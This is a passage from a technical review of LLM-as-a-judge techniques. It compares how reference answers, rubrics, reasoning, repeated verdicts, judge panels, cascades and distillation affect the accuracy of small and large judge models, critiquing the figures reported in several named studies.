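*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats the same behaviour as a fault. Its experiments replace the reference with one that conflicts with what the judge already believes, and judges often side with their own belief. This is a fault if the judge's knowledge is out of date, but a useful safeguard if the reference is wrong. A judge that can't solve the problem has little basis for telling which is the case. Small judges more often can't solve it, so they depend more on the quality of the reference.

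### RewardBench with guidelines

Zhou and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the stronger, more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google has not published either model's size. On RewardBench, the extra information was rating guidelines, not solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and with the guidelines.

| Category | Flash | Pro | Gap without | Gap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
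| Chat | 92.2 → 95.0 | 92.3 → 96.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Difficult chat | 63.5 → 77.2 | 80.6 → 89.7 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Safety | 87.7 → 90.2 | 87.5 → 94.7 | −0.2 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning | 85.1 → 89.6 | 92.0 → 96.8 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Overall | 82.1 → 88.0 | 88.1 → 94.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Flash gains 5.9 points from the guidelines, which is 98% of the 6.0 points by which it trailed Pro without them. A team that had been using Pro without guidelines could therefore switch to Flash with guidelines and lose only about 0.1 points. But Pro gains slightly more from the guidelines, so when both models have them the gap widens to 6.4 points. Flash then makes 2.1 times as many mistakes as Pro, up from 1.5 times without guidelines.

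For each of the ten subsets in the chat and safety categories, Gemini Pro wrote the guidelines by summarising what raters seemed to want in 20 rated responses. The judges then used those guidelines on every question in the subset. The guidelines are general, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain. The larger concern is that the guidelines describe how this benchmark's labels work.

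One of the safety subsets consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to terminate a computer program. Its guidelines include a warning not to treat a question about blowing up a balloon as a threat. A judge can use such guidelines only after someone has separated the harmless requests from the dangerous ones, and in practice that sorting is a large part of the judging.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a single guideline by hand for the difficult chat and reasoning categories, which account for 77% of Flash's overall gain and 55% of Pro's. In these two categories, the recovery ratio is 76%, and the gap between Flash and Pro narrowed from 12.0 points to 9.9. In the other two, the judges were level without guidelines, but Pro was 3 points ahead with them, perhaps because it had written those guidelines itself. The overall gap stayed nearly constant because these two changes roughly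 cancel out.

The results show what a team could gain by rating 20 examples of each type of task it cares about, but they are weaker evidence that either judge would improve on unfamiliar questions. Zhou and colleagues note that Pro with guidelines would rank third among the reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard, but those models had no instructions for each subset.

### Questions about images and olympiad problems

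Vibe-Eval is a set of 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by an expert. Zhou and colleagues had about five people compare two models' answers to each question and measured how strongly the judges' ratings correlated with the average human rating.

| Information given to the judge | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
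| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The reference answer is by far the most useful item. The guideline alone does nothing for Flash, but it adds 0.079 when Flash also has the reference. According to the printed example of the guideline, a correct answer may be concise, and a judge can apply that only if it can identify the correct answer.

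Flash and Pro score the same without the extra information, so there is no gap to close, and giving both models that information puts Pro 0.06 ahead. Pro even gains more than Flash from the image descriptions, although Pro wrote them and already had access to the same images.

Both judges ended up closer to the average rating than individual human raters were. But the human raters had also seen the reference answers, so part of the improvement comes from judges and raters relying on the same text. Zhou and colleagues describe the guidelines in one place as written to favour correctness over length, and in another as summaries of the human ratings for each question. Such summaries would leak the test labels to the judge. The result with the reference answer alone avoids this problem.

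The math test used olympiad problems from MathOdyssey, and GPT-4 Turbo could solve only about 10% of them. Experts compared 136 pairs of solutions. When given the official solution, Gemini Flash and the 27B Gemma 2 agreed with the experts more than any judge without it, including the large ones. But the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gained the most from the official solution. Its correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71.

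A program that only checked the final answers reached 0.60, ahead of all but the three best judges that were given reference solutions. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing the correct final answer. Judges can do better than the program when both solutions being compared are wrong but one gets further, because the program has to score that as a tie.

### Effects on the judge's biases

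Zhou and colleagues also counted how many of Gemini Pro's mistakes on Vibe-Eval a judge would make if it followed only a particular bias. Without privileged information, a preference for longer answers could account for 73.3% of the mistakes, a preference for the judge's own answers for 43.3%, and a preference for heavy formatting for 20.0%. With it, the shares were 63.6%, 45.5% and 9.1%. They conclude that privileged information reduces the biases towards length and formatting but not the one towards the judge's own answers.

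The samples seem to be very small. The percentages fit 30 mistakes without the extra information and 11 with it. If those are the real counts, mistakes involving formatting fell from 6 to 1, and mistakes favouring Pro's own answers fell from 13 to 5. The share of mistakes favouring Pro's own answers stayed the same only because other mistakes also became rarer. The fall in their number would agree with Krumdick and colleagues, who found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, and that human references reduced the difference.

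### Judging in a language the judge knows poorly

A reference can also help a judge with an unfamiliar language. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, trained a 7B model to solve maths problems in 18 languages, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge saw an English solution and decided which of two answers in a language such as Swahili was closer to it in meaning. The table gives its accuracy on three kinds of pair.

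| The two answers | No reference | English reference |
|---|---|---|
| One fully correct, one fully wrong | 76.4 | 85.8 |
| Same correct result, but one has faulty reasoning | 81.1 | 77.2 |
| Both results wrong, but one has sound reasoning | 46.5 | 59.9 |

The reference lowered accuracy on the second kind of pair, possibly because of how the researchers built the pairs. They attached the reasoning from one answer to the result of another, so faulty reasoning often doesn't fit the correct result that follows it. A judge without a reference can detect this mismatch without having the solution, while a judge with a reference may give more weight to the result, which is the same in both answers. Relying on mismatches would mislead a judge on the third kind of pair, where the answer with sound reasoning is the one whose result doesn't fit. On those pairs, the judge without a reference did slightly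 worse than guessing.

The reference also made the rankings more consistent. A judge that compares answers in pairs can produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles became more common as the number of answers grew, but they were consistently rarer when the judge had the reference. Consistency mattered in training because each answer's share of wins became part of its reward. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and the judge compared all 28 pairs in both orders.

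The model trained with the privileged judge was only slightly more accurate on average than the one trained with the ordinary judge (64.6% against 63.5%). It scored 3.2 points higher on the harder maths test and 1.1 higher on the easier one, but 1.0 lower on general knowledge. Automatic checks of the final result also contributed to the reward in both cases, which may have limited the judge's effect. The ordinary judge preferred the model trained with the privileged judge over the one trained with itself.

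### When many answers are acceptable

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares such a task with an open-ended one. On the task with one right answer (500 pairs), a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 without help, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage arises simply because a correct answer repeats it. On the open-ended task (310 summaries), a judge that had only a reference did no better than one without help.

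The paper concludes that references are harmful when they show only one of many acceptable outputs, but its evidence for harm is thin. With a reference, the judge wrongly flagged more of the correct sentences in the summaries, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods (p = 0.047 and 0.133). A safer conclusion is that the reference did not help.

Other results are mixed. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references make judges more accurate on open-ended instructions, both in pairwise comparisons and when scoring single answers. *L2-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges of language-teaching tasks. A prompt with a reference did at best slightly better than a plain one, and a prompt that combined a reference with written reasoning did worse. These judges are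 strong and may have needed the reference less. Some tasks have no suitable reference, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found with one of its datasets.

Law exams fall between the two kinds of task, because a case has a model solution but a student may argue for another. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, three open-weight judges compare each essay with the model solution, and the final score is the median of their scores. The judges are instructed to credit a departure from the model solution only if it is legally sound. Deciding that takes legal knowledge, which a small judge is likely to lack and the model solution can't fully replace.

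## Reasoning, examples and repeated judgements

Rubrics and reference answers give the judge information about the question. A team that has neither can let the judge reason before it decides, give it fuller instructions, or combine several verdicts. Reasoning added about 10 percentage points to small Qwen3 judges at each of three sizes, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Averaging verdicts helped small judges more than large ones, but it removes only random errors, not the many mistakes that judges share.

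### Reasoning before the verdict

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, which their developers call thinking mode. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes on RewardBench with judges of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They also tried four ways of helping a judge that doesn't reason first: labelled example pairs, a rubric written for each part of the benchmark, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combining the judge's verdicts from repeated judgements.

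The table gives plain averages of the accuracies in RewardBench's four categories. Compute is relative to the same judge without help.

| Help | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 | 1 |
| Seven examples | 56.4 | 71.8 | 83.6 | 8.1–9.1 |
| Rubric | 52.9 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7 | 70.9 | 85.3 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Repeated verdicts | 53.8 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 3 |
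| Thinking | 62.0 | 77.9 | 89.7 | 1.8–2.2 |

Thinking gave the largest gain at every size. The 1.7B judge with thinking nearly matched the 4B judge without it, a recovery ratio of 90%. But the 4B judge gained about as much from thinking, so the gap between them was 11.5 points without thinking and 11.7 with it. The 1.7B judge made 1.6 times as many mistakes as the 4B judge when neither used thinking, and 2.1 times as many when both did.

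The extra compute is modest, but the delay is greater than the compute suggests, because a model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its reasoning one token at a time. The main comparison also tests thinking and the other kinds of help separately, so it doesn't show how much a rubric would add to a judge that already uses thinking.

Most of the gain came from two categories. On maths and code, thinking raised the 4B judge from 77.1% to 96.1% and the 1.7B judge from 65.8% to 86.9%. On difficult chat pairs, it added 18.7 points at 4B and 13.5 at 1.7B, but raised the 0.6B judge only from 44.5% to 46.6%, still worse than guessing.

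On safety pairs, thinking added 3.5 points at 4B and less than half a point at the other sizes. A rubric raised accuracy much more, from 84.2% to 95.3% for the 4B judge and from 71.6% to 84.5% for the 1.7B judge. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the rubric stating what to refuse and how, since the right verdict depends on that policy. They describe the rubric's advantage as consistent across sizes, but the rubric lowered the 0.6B judge's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%.

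Other experiments suggest that reasoning helps mainly when the judge has something to work out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten reasoning models mark answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The models were as accurate at low reasoning effort as at medium effort, much as in Lin's tests with official exam answers.

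### Why some small judges can't use detailed instructions

Fuller instructions sometimes help only the larger judges. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, began with 37 models and five styles of prompt. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on 534 items, deciding, for example, whether an answer encourages harm, damages a brand's reputation or agrees with a reference. The researchers conclude that extra guidance, such as examples of how to judge, improves most models of 14B and above, but that most smaller ones can't use it.

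The evidence for a threshold at 14B parameters is weak. The final comparison included only 12 models, and only three of the open ones were smaller than 14B. In the detailed results, the complex prompts worked best for models of 32B and above and for Qwen2.5 14B, but not for Mistral Small (24B). GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't benefit either. Also, a single person labelled all the items.

Still, the result seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics help the smallest judges most. The most likely reason is that the two kinds of guidance provide different information. Biskupski and Kleber's prompts explain in general terms how to recognise things like harmful content, which a 7B model can already do roughly, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics supply medical facts that a model of that size may well lack.

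*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. GPT-4o wrote principles for judging the answers to each question, and the researchers kept those that had led it to the right verdict. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, these principles raised Gemma 2 27B from 59.1% to 68.0% and GPT-4o from 76.1% to 77.8%. The weaker judge gained about five times as much, which narrowed the gap between the two from 17.0 points to 9.8. The researchers used the correct labels to select the principles, so the gains are probably larger than a team without labels could expect.

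Prompt length explains less, because in Jayarao and colleagues' tests the seven examples made the prompts longest by far but added 4.2 to 4.5 points at every size. The short rubrics added 0.9 points at 0.6B, 3.6 at 1.7B and 4.9 at 4B. These rubrics applied to a whole part of the benchmark rather than a single question, so they are closer to Biskupski and Kleber's general instructions, which also helped larger judges more. Long prompts may also make judges more likely to format their verdicts incorrectly. With the most complex prompt, open models of up to 32B returned a correctly formatted verdict on only 74% to 85% of the jailbreak items, each of which contains two questions and two answers.

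Whether guidance helps also depends on the task. Biskupski and Kleber dropped models that did poorly in a first round, so the small judges that remained already had high scores and little room to improve. The 1.7B judge gained 12.9 points from a safety rubric, which shows that a model far below 14B can follow general instructions when those instructions are enough to decide the answer. These results therefore don't support a fixed size threshold. A small judge can use guidance that supplies a missing fact or rule, as long as it has the skill to apply it.

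Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison shows that detailed prompts can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes while barely changing its accuracy. Their judges were right about the exam answers 96.5% of the time on average, and the level of detail in the prompt changed this by only 0.4 percentage points. But 81.3% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct with the shortest prompt, compared with 52.4% with the longest. A judge of average accuracy, which makes 21 mistakes on the 600 answers, would wrongly accept 17 and wrongly reject 4 with the shortest prompt, compared with 11 and 10 with the longest.

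The 96.5% figure is probably too high. For most questions, the researchers treated the verdict that at least 90% of their judges agreed on as the correct label, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made counts as correct. All ten judges were fairly capable models, so the results provide little evidence about very small ones.

On a second task, rating how toxic a sentence is, detailed prompts did bring the judges closer to human ratings. Much of the improvement came on one poorly chosen scale, which ran from −3 to 3. The judges rated toxicity too high on it, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. The detailed prompts explained what each number meant.

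### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose k judges score the same answer. Each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs². Averaging divides the sum by k, and so its variance by k²:

Var(average) = [ks² + k(k − 1)ρs²] / k² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores gives an error variance of s²(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6s², where s² is the variance for a single judge. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by 23%. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 0.2s² and the typical error would fall by 55%. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.5s² at this correlation.

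By the same formula, a panel of k judges with correlation ρ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. The formula leaves out constant bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

The formula also applies to one judge asked the same question several times. Part of the judge's error is random and changes with each attempt. The rest repeats every time, and ρ is the repeated part's share of the error variance. Averaging should therefore help a small judge more than a large one if the small judge's errors are mostly random, and do almost nothing if they mostly repeat.

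### Asking the same judge several times

In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) tested averaging repeated scores from each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose parameter counts are unpublished. Each judge scored four answers per question from 1 to 10, with reasoning mode switched off. A question counted as correct only if the right answer alone had the highest average score. Costs are relative to the cost of scoring each answer once with the full model.

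| Judge | 1 score | 3 scores | 8 scores | Cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 74.8 | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 65.4 | 71.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging repeated scores raised the smallest model, nano, by 19.1 points, which brought it level with a single score from the full model at less than half the price. Unlike reasoning, averaging also narrowed the gap when it was applied to every judge. The full model's lead fell from 19.4 points to 10.1 over nano, and from 6.9 to 2.3 over mini.

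Adding one sentence about what matters in each category, such as valid reasoning in maths, raised the averaged scores to 83.6% for the full model and 81.5% for mini. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, a later version of the study, adds Anthropic's Claude models. In that version, combining the added sentence with averaging reaches up to 85.8%, a gain of 13.5 points, and small models again benefit most from averaging.

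Much of this gain comes from breaking ties, which Lail counts as mistakes. With one score per answer, the full model's scores tied on 353 of about 1,730 questions. Averages of eight scores rarely coincide, so only 77 ties remained. Ties fell by 16 percentage points but accuracy rose by only 9.8, so the judge picked a wrong answer outright more often, on about 14% of questions instead of 8%. Choosing randomly between the tied answers would have added up to 10 points to the single-score result. If small models produce more ties, part of their larger gain has the same cause.

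Averaging helped much less in a test that broke ties at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. It writes its own principles for the question, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers ran it several times with different random choices of words and added up the scores. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 67.9% with one run, 70.6% with 8 and 71.0% with 32. The 3.1-point gain overstates the benefit of repeated runs, because a single run reached 69.9% when the model chose the likeliest word at each step, and 32 runs improved on that by 1.1 points.

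Discarding bad judgements worked better than keeping them all. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a written judgement is right, and counted only the half that it rated highest. With 32 runs, this raised accuracy to 72.8%. Repeating the judgement doesn't help ordinary scalar reward models, because they return the same number every time. A model that wrote a critique, which varied between runs, before giving a scalar score gained only 0.3 points from eight runs.

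On RewardBench, the 27B DeepSeek-GRM with 32 runs performed about as well as a 671B model trained in the same way, and the researchers conclude that extra computation when judging can improve results more than extra parameters. But the 671B model judged only once and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 32 runs of the 27B model need roughly 23 times as much computation as one run of the large model. Repeated runs make sense here for a team that can't fit the large model on its hardware, but they don't save compute.

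In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, repeating pairwise verdicts added only 0.5 to 1.8 points and took three times the compute. A choice between A and B has no intermediate values for repetition to reveal, so repeating it can correct only verdicts that vary between runs.

Asking a judge to check its own verdict works less well than asking it again from scratch. Biskupski and Kleber showed six models their own first verdicts and explanations and told them to correct any errors. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, and it fell most for the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

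### Panels of different judges

Different models might make different mistakes, which would lower ρ. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Three of the tests concern relations between sentences, and the correct label is the majority view of 100 people.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Worth in independent judges |
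|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 2.0 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' mistakes was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.60, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap with independent judges.

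A panel can still help. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI individually, 4.5 points below their majority vote. A panel is a reasonable precaution for a team that doesn't know which judge is best because it has no labelled examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging for this reason. Combining three models brought average ratings of sentiment and toxicity 35% to 37% closer to the human ones, presumably because some models rated too high and others too low. However, in Liu, Harrington and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2026), a plain average of two judges did worse as a training signal than the better judge alone.

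How well a panel can perform also depends on what it judges. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. They set aside one of three human raters and measured how closely that person and the judges matched the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, which the table converts to approximate correlations.

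| What the judges rated | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer does the task | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Natural use of language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Invented content | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the first question, which has a checkable answer, two judges together were enough to beat one person. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of judges would reach the human level on the other two questions. This is plausible for natural use of language but much less secure for invented content, where the remaining difference is tiny and they extrapolated it from only five judges. Averaging helped on all three questions, but most of the benefit came from the first few judges.

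### Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge

A cascade lets a cheap judge decide the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. This can fail because the cheap judge's uncertainty may be a poor guide to its errors. Lail used the spread of GPT-5.4 mini's eight scores to measure uncertainty, but the spread's correlation with correctness was only −0.13. Using the spread to decide how many scores to request from the full model reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while simply averaging mini's scores reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

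Shared mistakes cause a second problem. A cascade can differ from the expensive judge alone only on the cases that the cheap judge decides itself. It gains accuracy where the cheap judge is right and the expensive one would have been wrong, and loses accuracy where the reverse is true. If the two make the same mistakes, accuracy changes little.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this with two cheap models, Jev and Decider, that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. In 27 accuracy comparisons with Jev, they were clearly ahead in four and clearly behind in four, and the rest showed no clear difference. The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven datasets and found that 96.0% of three LLM judges' verdicts on those cases gave the same wrong answer. If the judges' mistakes were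 independent apart from shared tendencies, such as marking too low, the figure would have been about 50%.

Some of these may not be real mistakes. Most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the human raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. For instance, on a set of learners' essays, 36% of the human marks were in the top two levels, while Jev and the three LLM judges each gave such marks at most about 4% of the time. A larger model can't fix such an omission if it reads the same instructions.

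As a result, the cascades saved money but added little accuracy. Even with the best threshold for passing on a case, cascades that began with Jev beat the best individual judge by at most 2.7 points. With more expensive models as the second judge, the largest improvement over every individual judge was 1.7 points. But on seven of nine datasets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. This fell to four datasets when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper. The shared mistakes make the saving safer, because skipping the second judge does little harm when it would have given the same wrong answer.

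### Why agreement and consistency don't show accuracy

When two judges agree, how much more trustworthy the verdict is depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 94% of the verdicts they agree on are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but only 80% of those verdicts are correct, so the second judge adds no information.

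Real judges fall in between. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same ability. In the tests with Jev, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets that used graded marks. On one, a set of assistant replies, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

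Consistency can mislead in the same way, and small judges are often very consistent. In Biskupski and Kleber's repeated tests, Gemma 2 9B changed its verdicts less often than GPT-4o, the most accurate judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared scores from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with those of nine people. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and Llama's were 23 points too high on average.

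The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is unusually high for open-ended answers, and all the answers came from one very weak model. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to other tests. But they show that repetition doesn't fix consistent errors. Averaging Llama's three scores changes almost nothing, because nearly all of its error is the same each time.

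## Training small judges on the verdicts of large ones

Training can correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, which repeating the judgement can't do. A team can have a large judge label thousands of answers once, train a small judge on those labels, and then run only the small one. On answers like those in its training data, the small judge's verdicts are often close to the large judge's. In one test, a simple classifier attached to a 1.7B model matched GPT-4o's verdicts far better than an 8B model that wrote its verdicts out did. But most such figures measure agreement with the large judge, not correctness, and they fall when the questions change or when different models write the answers.

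### Verdicts, reasoning, rewards and probes

The simplest method is to train the small model to copy the large judge's verdicts. The large judge compares each pair of answers and returns A or B. Training on the same pairs then raises the probability that the small model gives to the large judge's choice. Raychev and colleagues trained their small judges on every pair in both orders, so that favouring one position would not reduce their training loss.

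A small judge can also learn to reproduce the large model's written analysis word by word, along with the verdict. Developers usually discard analyses that reach the wrong verdict, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them, training the judge to make an analysis with the right verdict more likely relative to one with the wrong verdict. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained some judges this way in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. In another variant, STaR, the small model writes its own analyses instead of copying the large model's, and trains on those that reach the right verdict.

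Reinforcement learning needs only the labels. The small judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and a program rewards each one according to its verdict. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards within that group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight analyses reach the right verdict and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right analyses have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training then makes text like the two right analyses more likely and text like the other six less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

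Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a bonus that looks useful. Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct verdicts whenever the judge was mostly right in both orders. Doubling every correct reward in a group doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and the bonus has practically no effect.

A probe leaves the language model unchanged. The model reads the question, the answer and a criterion, and a program records its internal state h at the last token, which in a 1.7B model is a list of about 2,000 numbers. The probe turns these numbers into a probability:

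P(criterion met) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a verdict takes a single pass over the prompt.

### Four recipes at 4 billion parameters

Raychev and colleagues compared several ways to train a 4B Qwen3 judge of creative writing. The labels came from Gold, their 32B judge trained on Reddit votes.

| Training | Agreement with Gold (%) |
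|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| Own reasoning (STaR) | 60.7 |
| Reasoning copied from Qwen3 32B | 64.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.2 |

Reinforcement learning won easily, but copying reasoning put the student at a disadvantage. Gold outputs only a verdict, so the reasoning can't have come from it and apparently came from the ordinary Qwen3 32B, which had not learned the Reddit voters' tastes. A student that copies this text learns how a general-purpose model discusses stories, and only indirectly what Gold prefers. STaR is also limited, because it can only reinforce analyses that the 4B model already writes. In reinforcement learning, every reward came directly from Gold's labels.

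The ranking also depends on how long the training runs. In a separate experiment with the same kind of judge, agreement with Gold rose from 59.7% at the start to 64.5% after 100 steps, 71.5% after 200 and 82.3% after 300, by which point the judge had written about 38,000 analyses. A team that stopped after 100 steps would have found reinforcement learning no better than copied reasoning.

The table leaves out the simplest recipe, copying Gold's verdicts without any reasoning. Raychev and colleagues trained judges this way at five sizes. These judges agreed with Gold much more often than untrained models did, though less often than judges trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised copying can therefore work well, depending on what the student copies. The R3 judges, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, also improved considerably on RM-Bench. Raychev and colleagues use their comparison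 only to justify their choice of recipe, and it covers one model, one subject and one set of labels.

### JudgeLRM: the same data, copied or rewarded

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 3B and 7B parameters. They trained the models on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, each of which gives two answers a score from 1 to 10 apiece.

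The small judge's training reward has several parts. Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 5, and the small judge scores them 9 and 5. The judge gets 2.0 for ranking them correctly, 0.6 for coming close to GPT-4's scores, 0.2 for separating them at least as widely as GPT-4 did, and 1.0 for the correct format, a total of 3.8. If it had scored them 5 and 8, it would have lost 1.5 for the wrong ranking and gained only the 1.0 for format, a total of −0.5.

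The table gives agreement with GPT-4 on one test set, and agreement and F1 against human labels on another.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 72.3 | 68.5 | 51.6 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 77.7 | 72.1 |
| 7B, untrained | 76.9 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 82.0 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
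| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 78.3 | 75.1 |
| JudgeLM 33B, fine-tuned | 89.0 | 75.2 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 78.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 | – | 66.5 | 61.8 |

The two methods agree with GPT-4's labels almost equally well, but reinforcement learning agrees more with human labels, by 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B. Testing the judges only on GPT-4's labels would have missed most of this advantage. The 7B judge also has a slightly higher F1 than DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly a hundred times larger.

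Both methods also reduced the effect of size. The 7B judge's lead over the 3B judge in F1 on human labels fell from 8.2 points to 1.9 with fine-tuning and 2.9 with reinforcement learning. The pattern is less clear for agreement, because the untrained 3B model agreed with people more often than the untrained 7B model did.

Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that judging is largely a reasoning task. Across five subject areas, reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning was greater where a larger share of the questions required reasoning. A straight line fits the results well (R² = 0.95), but there are only five points. An extra reward for longer reasoning did not improve the judge, leaving agreement at 78.3% and lowering F1 from 75.1 to 71.3. Removing the bonuses for closeness and separation, which left only the rewards for format and correct ranking, lowered F1 to 70.4.

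### Mistakes that the test can't see

Every trained judge in the table agrees with people more often than GPT-4 does, even though it learned from GPT-4's judgements. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-4, because its figures come from an earlier paper and even the untrained 3B model agrees with people slightly more often than it does. Still, a trained judge can outperform the model it learned from, depending on what kind of mistakes that model makes.

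The large judge's random mistakes largely cancel out over many training examples, but the small judge learns its consistent ones, such as a preference for longer answers. If the small judge is then tested on the large judge's labels, these mistakes are counted as correct.

Suppose the teacher is right on 79 of 100 pairs. One student judges every pair correctly, and another copies the teacher perfectly. Measured against the teacher's labels, the first student scores 79% and the second 100%, though their true accuracies are 100% and 79%. Testing against the teacher's labels therefore ranks the two students in the wrong order, and adding more test data labelled by the same teacher would not correct this.

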